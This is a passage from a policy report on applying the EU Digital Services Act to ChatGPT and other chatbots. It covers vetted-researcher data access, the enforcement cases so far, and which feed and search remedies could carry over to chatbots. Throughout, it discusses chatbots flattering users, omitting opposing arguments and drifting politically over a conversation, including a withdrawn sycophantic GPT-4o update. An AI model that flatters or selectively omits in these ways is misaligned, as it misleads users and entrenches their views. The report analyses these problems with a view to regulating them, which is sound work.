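Article 40(12) lets researchers apply directly to the company for public data. They don't need a university post, and people at non-profit organisations qualify. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and ask only for what they need to study systemic risks in the EU. The company must provide access without undue delay, and in real time where possible. If it refuses, researchers can complain to a national regulator or the Commission. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), the Commission doesn't rule on individual refusals but looks for signs that a company is breaking the rule systematically.

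For internal data, Article 40(4) sends the request through national regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators. A request for OpenAI's data would go like this:

1. A researcher at a university or other non-commercial research organisation applies through an online portal, stating which data they want, which systemic risk they are studying, who is paying, and how they will keep the data safe.
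2. They can apply to Ireland's regulator or to the one in their own country. The home regulator gives an initial assessment, but the Irish one decides.
3. Within 80 working days, the Irish regulator either sends OpenAI a formal request or tells the researcher why it won't. It can extend the deadline.
4. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide.
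5. The researcher receives the data or analyses them inside a secure system, and must publish the results free of charge.

Eighty working days is sixteen weeks. Someone who applied at the start of January 2027 might wait until late April for the regulator's decision, and until late May if OpenAI then asked for changes.

Researchers also have to know what data to ask for. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but the existing ones are highly superficial, according to Bruns's report of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Researchers particularly want records of companies' A/B tests.

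### What is public when conversations are private

The public-data route was made for posts that anybody can read. The law covers data "publicly accessible" in a service's online interface, and almost nothing that people read on ChatGPT is publicly accessible in the ordinary sense. Custom GPTs that users have published are an exception. Conversations that users share by link are a less clear case. Anyone with the link can open one, but Lorente and Gardhouse point out that ChatGPT has no public directory of them, and sending a link to a friend does not mean agreeing to take part in research.

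On this narrow reading, researchers would get a list of custom GPTs and very little of what the public actually learns from ChatGPT.

Article 40(12) can also be read more broadly. It expressly covers search engines, and a Google results page doesn't exist until someone types a query. The provision would give researchers little if it excluded results produced on request. By the same reasoning, the answer that any new user would get from ChatGPT is publicly accessible, even though it isn't already displayed on a page. OpenAI would then have to let qualified researchers put large numbers of questions to the app itself, instead of to the programming interface, whose answers can differ. An audit that would take months at the rate the app allows might then take a few days.

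Bruns reports that companies and researchers still disagree about what is public even on ordinary platforms, so OpenAI will probably contest the broader reading. Neither reading would give researchers access to what ChatGPT tells someone who has confided in it for a year. For that, they need donated conversations or the internal-data route.

### What the requests have produced

The internal-data route opened on 29 October 2025, 20 months late. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, though some concerned AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that a Commission official said at the time that the process was improving and regulators were getting closer to granting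 access. Regulators had still approved none of the applications by mid-September, and no approval had been reported by early December.

*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes what went wrong with their rejected request for data. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The subject clearly fit the law, because the Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks. With a colleague, they asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface didn't reliably supply, and for internal material such as TikTok's guidelines on enforcing its rules. They applied through the Dutch regulator on the first day they could, and the Irish regulator turned them down on 19 February 2026.

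The application failed on five of seven conditions. The team worked full-time at Dutch universities, but hadn't proved that they qualified as vetted researchers because their documents weren't in an official language of Ireland. The regulator also wanted more detail on their commercial independence, their data security, why they needed these data over this period, and how they would publish results without exposing personal data. Goanta and Iamnitchi don't blame the regulator. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, but concluded that it is a legal procedure and that a university needs to involve its lawyers and security staff from the start. They also applied before much of the official guidance existed, so later applicants may do better.

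Still, their case suggests that data for research on chatbots will be hard to get. TikTok videos are mostly public, and the team knew roughly what data TikTok held. ChatGPT conversations are more sensitive, and researchers requesting them would know less about how OpenAI stores them.

AlgorithmWatch has tried to use the same route to study AI answers. In the week that route opened, the group asked for figures on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at the AI Overview. It suspects that the summaries threaten media pluralism by taking visitors away from news sites. The group's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* reports that it had also joined publishers and other organisations in a complaint to Germany's regulator about the rollout. Italy has also referred Google to the Commission.

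While that request was pending, Agarwal and Sen ran their browser-extension experiment on clicks. Unlike Google's records, the experiment couldn't show what happened to particular newspapers or across the EU. But it produced results within months and didn't need a regulator's permission.

AlgorithmWatch also found AI Overviews that named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor months after he had left office. When it tested again, overviews on politics had become rarer, but it couldn't tell whether this was because of the complaint or for another reason. Google's risk assessment should have explained how the company decided when to show overviews on politics, but AlgorithmWatch didn't know whether Google had done one before the launch.

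### Enforcement so far

The Commission has enforced access to public data more firmly. It has opened proceedings against X, Meta, TikTok and AliExpress, partly over suspected failures to provide such data. AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025, and that October the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok.

X's case went furthest. The Commission issued preliminary findings against X in July 2024, partly for keeping researchers from public data, and fined it €120 million in December 2025. In July 2026 it approved X's plan for complying with the law, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The Commission can therefore force a company to change, but getting to an approved plan took two years from the preliminary findings, even though the data researchers wanted were posts that anyone could already read.

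Scott and Jahangir found that most companies treated AI as an emerging threat in their own 2025 reports, but this year they discuss generative AI in their assessments of many different harms. Google added the risks of people discussing suicide with AI and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. AliExpress wrote about fake reviews. X, which the Commission is investigating over sexual images made with Grok, acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce but mainly discussed images made elsewhere.

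None of these examples concerns an AI answer that leaves out an argument or tells people what they want to hear about politics. Three of the four are about fake or harmful material that people make with AI, a kind of problem platforms already knew how to describe. Google's example shows that a company can use the same process for harms that arise inside a conversation. X's treatment of Grok shows that a company can technically discuss AI while saying little about its own system.

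### Whether chatbots need rules of their own

People who think the Digital Services Act suits chatbots point out that its central duty, to examine the harm a service might do, applies whether the service ranks posts or writes paragraphs. Burges Salmon, a law firm, reads the designation as confirming that what a service does counts for more than what its maker calls it. Lorente and Gardhouse think that ChatGPT's risks are comparable to those of the largest platforms and search engines, so treating it as both would close most of the gap. This approach also spares the EU years of negotiating a new law while hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT.

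João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, argues that ChatGPT works partly as a search engine and partly as a platform, but also resembles a publisher of its own content, which neither DSA category was written to cover. AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* finds shortcomings in how both the DSA and the AI Act address AI search.

The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, but these probably don't include flattery that makes millions of people slightly more certain of their opinions. The risks that its expert group singled out include biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over models and large-scale manipulation. Deliberate political persuasion might count as manipulation. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Politico that the guidance concentrates on existential risks more than on fundamental rights.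 But he also sees the designation as a chance to examine ChatGPT's design decisions under the DSA.

Another objection is the cost of compliance. Verfassungsblog cites estimates of $150 million to €260 million a year for one large platform. OpenAI can afford this, but Verfassungsblog warns that such costs can protect big companies from new competitors. However, a chatbot with fewer than 45 million users in the EU is exempt from the strictest duties.

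The two sides are closer than they seem, because the claim that the DSA fits depends heavily on a broad reading of "related systems". If the Commission accepts that reading, it can question OpenAI about flattery, memory and omitted arguments in every kind of conversation. If it covers only answers that involve a web search, the critics' objection will hold for more than half of what ChatGPT writes.

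A new law for chatbots wouldn't by itself make enforcement faster. DSA investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog, and the US government has threatened trade measures over them. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days of users' complaints, but if it hadn't, the Commission might still have been gathering evidence when OpenAI replaced the model.

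## Which remedies designed for feeds can be applied to chatbots

Article 35 of the DSA requires OpenAI to reduce the risks it finds but leaves the choice of measures largely to OpenAI. Critics of feeds and search engines have been proposing such measures for years, and platforms, researchers and regulators have tried several. Some would suit a chatbot with little change, but others work only because a feed is a list of things that other people wrote.

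### Switching off personalisation

The best-known proposal is to show a feed's newest posts first. It has disappointed its supporters because it didn't reduce hostility between the parties in the large experiments.

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of a chronological feed is a chat without stored memory, which OpenAI could offer to comply with Article 38. This should work better than a chronological feed in one respect, because people who switch off X's algorithm still see the accounts it led them to follow, while a chatbot that can't draw on earlier chats starts afresh.

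But a newest-first feed replaces the company's judgment with a simple rule, and a chatbot has no such rule. Without memory, the chatbot would answer a resident's question about the nuclear plant however its training and system prompt led it to. Two neighbours' answers would be more alike but not necessarily more complete. The out-of-work electrician would also have to explain their situation again every time.

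### Letting users say what they want

Feeds have long offered buttons such as "See less often". Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use these controls and that they often do little. Their own system, CTRL-Rec, lets a user type a request in ordinary words and adds one term to the usual score:

new score = old score + *w* × *v*

Here *v* estimates how well a post satisfies the request, and *w* is the weight the platform gives to requests. In the earlier example, the furious post scored 1.13 and the cost study 0.70. Suppose the resident asks for "facts about the cost, not arguments", and *v* is 0.9 for the study and 0.1 for the post. The study then ranks first once *w* exceeds (1.13 − 0.70) / (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.54. (In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues combined two rankings instead of the raw scores, because this worked better.)

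Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd tried the system. They felt more in control and more satisfied, and their engagement did not fall. The test was very small, and it covered films, where few people need protection from their own preferences.

Chatbots already take requests in ordinary words, so this remedy needs almost no adapting. A user can save a custom instruction such as "always give me the best argument against my view". But the people who would do this probably need it least, and others can just as easily tell the chatbot not to challenge them.

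*AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) proposes software that works for the user without the platform's help. It follows the platform's links to related items, and a language model then picks a list that meets the user's wishes. In a simulation with 100 users from a film database, the software managed to recommend five older and five newer films 68% of the time, while the ordinary recommender never did.

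A similar program could put the resident's question to several chatbots and point out what each one left out. It would need several answers to every question, and it would miss anything that all the chatbots omitted.

### Ranking for something other than engagement

The largest test of feeds ranked for other goals comes from Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They built a browser extension that reordered, replaced or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X, and ran it for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the platforms' own ranking. The others got one of five replacements:

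- moving up posts that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned;
- doing the same, and also moving down insults and moral outrage;
- replacing political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of the two parties;
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value;
- adding news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

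Taken together, the five methods narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The gap usually grows by about that much in two and a half years in the United States. Part of the change came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party. Only moving outrage down and adding news had statistically clear effects on their own. News knowledge, well-being and support for partisan violence didn't measurably change.

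The effect on hostility is small and only just statistically significant, and hostility was one of ten outcomes the team tested. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because their browser extension didn't reach phones and because politicians and journalists would adapt what they post. The Polish party's example makes the second reason plausible, but a study using a browser extension can't test it.

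The paper's subtitle, which describes reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", is a little generous. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, though it rose by 0.32 on X. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that a calmer one was a relief, but quotes Stray saying the team doesn't know why time on X rose. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes.

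A chatbot company could build similar goals into its reward, where even a small bonus can greatly change how often the chatbot agrees with users. But it would have to reward different things, because moving outrage down was one of the two methods that clearly worked on feeds, and a chatbot's answers contain little outrage to remove. The method based on approval from both parties fits the problem better, because a reply that flatters one side would get less approval from the other. On feeds, though, this method had no clear effect on hostility by itself. It would also penalise true statements that one party dislikes, so a company would have to avoid using it on questions with settled answers.

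### Asking people later

Engagement and thumbs-up ratings both record a quick reaction. Meta, for example, has tried to improve on these signals by surveying people about whether a post was worth their time, but Carroll and colleagues note that platforms get too little feedback of this kind to make much use of it. Short A/B tests can also mislead. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking.

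A chatbot company could ask users a month later how its advice had turned out, and train on their answers. This would work well when users soon find out whether the advice was good, as they often do with advice about a lease or a piece of code. But a resident who was told that a new power plant would halve electricity bills might not find out for ten years, and someone the chatbot flattered about a quarrel may stay pleased indefinitely. On political questions, the later survey would mostly record the same approval users gave at first. It might be better to test whether users can state the case against their own view, since flattery wouldn't help them do that.

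### Showing a wider range of views

Showing people a broader range of information has some of the most encouraging evidence. Leung and Urminsky found that broader chatbot answers changed people's beliefs and seemed just as useful as narrow ones. Ghasemian and colleagues told language models to reorder YouTube's suggestions to make them more varied. The new order was less closely tailored to the viewer than one based only on personalisation, but still more relevant than YouTube's own.

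Showing people opposing views may even work better in a chatbot than in a feed. People can scroll past an unwelcome article, but an opposing argument in the middle of an answer is harder to skip. A chatbot can also put a claim next to the reply to it, which happens in a feed only by chance. However, people then read the chatbot's version of the opposing argument rather than the words of someone who holds that view.

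### Visible sources and publishers who withdraw

Search engines show their sources automatically, and regulators now want AI answers to do the same. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to attribute publishers' content in AI search results with clear links. These links are useful, though few people open them. A chatbot would also have to show alternatives, such as a short list of pages that disagree with its answer, to replace what a list of search results offered.

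Under the same order, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers withhold their work from its AI features, down to single pages, and must not rank them lower in ordinary results for doing so. *Google’s Interference with Freedom of Speech and Consumer Access to News*, a 2025 complaint by the British campaign group Foxglove and two associations, had objected that publishers couldn't keep their work out of AI Overviews without losing their snippets in ordinary results or disappearing from search. The order also covers model training and Google's AI products outside search. The CMA gave Google nine months to comply in full.

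Google began offering its AI search opt-out in June and was extending it worldwide by the end of August (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*). But publishers couldn't yet see how many clicks the AI features sent them (Southern, 2026, *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data*), and some decided to wait for those figures before testing the opt-out (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). Google didn't supply click data until 1 December (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*), so it is too early to say whether the opt-out helps publishers.

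Being able to withdraw their articles may not help most publishers. If the local newspaper withdraws its article on the plant and Google writes the overview from other sites, the overview still appears above the newspaper's link and may take about half its visits, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The newspaper gets those visits back only if Google can't write an overview without its article, which is most likely when nobody else has reported the story. Even then, another site can repeat the newspaper's cost estimate and let Google use it. Publishers would have much more bargaining power if they withdrew together.

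An opt-out protects the people who paid for the reporting, but it can also make answers worse for readers. In the earlier example of the river, a chatbot had a 60% chance of taking most of its sources from the lobby group. If one of the four independent publishers opts out, that chance rises to 71%.

### Sharing Google's search data with chatbots

Competition is another way to limit a gatekeeper. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires Google to give rival search engines anonymised data on what people search for, see and click. The data Google first provided were of little use to them. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a query was included only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, and that the data were on average four and a half months old on delivery. The 30-user threshold would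 have let through a search for "nuclear plant" but might well have excluded the same search with the name of a town added.

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission told Google how to comply with its duty to share search data, and it made chatbots that search the web eligible to receive the data. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* requires a chatbot to have at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU, and either two years of operation there or more than €50 million in investment. The chatbot must also pass an independent audit before receiving any data. Google may charge roughly the cost of sharing the data plus a reasonable return. The recipient may use the data to improve its search, for example in deciding which pages to retrieve, but not to train general-purpose models or copy Google's results. Sharing must begin in January 2027, according to the Commission's press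 release, so nobody yet knows whether the remedy works.

Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026), written about the April draft, questions whether the scheme should include chatbots. It argues that they don't automatically meet the legal definition of a search engine, and that the data might strengthen them at the expense of small traditional search engines. Europe could then be replacing one gatekeeper with another that it understands less well.

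Even if the scheme works, it will improve only a chatbot's retrieval. It won't change how the model words its answers or the answers it gives without searching. Rivals that learn from Google's click data may also favour the sites Google's users already visit, so having more companies wouldn't necessarily expose users to a wider range of views.

The Commission's method would also be hard to apply to chatbots if a regulator wanted OpenAI to share its conversations. It protects privacy partly by deleting unusually long queries and queries with rare words. This leaves plenty of ordinary searches, but it would probably delete much of what makes chatbot conversations informative.

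### What developers have promised

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness, the foundation, means that OpenAI's models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets. A user's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

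Serving what people value is a better aim than earning a thumbs-up, and it allows a chatbot to tell a resident something unwelcome. But it is harder to check, because an outsider can test whether a chatbot follows a detailed rule, while "care" could justify either a blunt answer or a soothing one. The Model Spec resembles the code X published without the weights, since it lists the considerations but not how much each counted in training.

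Tests of even-handedness are easier to check. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic sent models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, and a Claude model judged whether the two responses were equally thorough and willing. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and GPT-5 89%. OpenAI's estimate that under 0.01% of replies show political bias came from its own test, which used about 500 questions covering 100 topics from five political angles. The grader checked for faults such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own.

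All those models are now old, and both companies used their own models as graders. A more serious limit is that the tests score replies to single requests, mostly about American politics. They would not detect the drift that Timoneda found over seven messages, or any effect of a year of stored memory. A test of paired requests also rewards symmetry, so a chatbot can get full marks even if it leaves the cost overruns out of its answers to both supporters and opponents.

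### Who decides what is balanced

Most of these remedies require someone to decide what a good answer contains. Critics object that a rule requiring balance gives that decision to a regulator or a company, which may have its own political interests. The objection is stronger for chatbots than for feeds, because a regulator's misjudgment can remove an argument from an answer instead of just moving it down the page.

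The judgments involved are also unreliable. To measure conspiratorial and extreme videos, Ghasemian and colleagues had two research assistants label 300 videos. The two agreed only moderately (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a third person settled the disputes. When the study's software flagged a video, the final human label agreed only 62% of the time. A company that demoted everything such software flagged would demote a good deal of legitimate argument too.

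One reply is that no alternative is neutral. Ghasemian and colleagues call the wording of a ranking instruction a value-laden choice, and *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* makes the same point about training. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. This is true, so leaving companies alone doesn't avoid the problem, but the lack of a neutral option doesn't show that a government would choose better.

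If each user defines balance, no central authority has to, but the filter bubble returns. A panel with members from every party is a fairer way to define it, though the members can all overlook the same things, as the editors of American network news once did.

The most persuasive reply is that a regulator can demand a good deal without defining balance. It can require a company to give people with different politics the same facts, whatever those facts are. It can also require the company to publish the instructions it gives its chatbot on disputed subjects and let outsiders check which arguments the answers omit. Voters, journalists and rival companies can then argue about whether the omissions are justified, as they do with newspapers. A rule that dictated how many sentences to give each side of the nuclear dispute would be much harder to defend, and it would reward people for inventing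 an opposing side.

| Remedy for feeds or search | Nearest equivalent for a chatbot | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Newest-first order | None, because an answer has no neutral order | Without equivalent |
| No use of stored personal data | Chat without memory | Transferable |
| Requests in ordinary words | Custom instructions | Transferable |
| Moving other people's hostile posts down | None, because the chatbot writes the text | Without equivalent |
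| Promoting posts that both parties value | Rewarding answers that raters from both parties value | Transferable with changes |
| Surveys about long-term satisfaction | Asking later how advice turned out | Transferable with changes, but weak on politics |
| A wider range of views in the list | Main opposing arguments in the answer | Transferable with changes |
| Visible sources | Citations plus pages that disagree | Transferable with changes |
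| Publisher control over search listings | Opt-out from AI answers | Transferable with changes |
| Sharing search data with rivals | The same data for chatbots that search | Transferable, for retrieval only |
| Published ranking criteria | Published behaviour rules and even-handedness tests | Transferable with changes |
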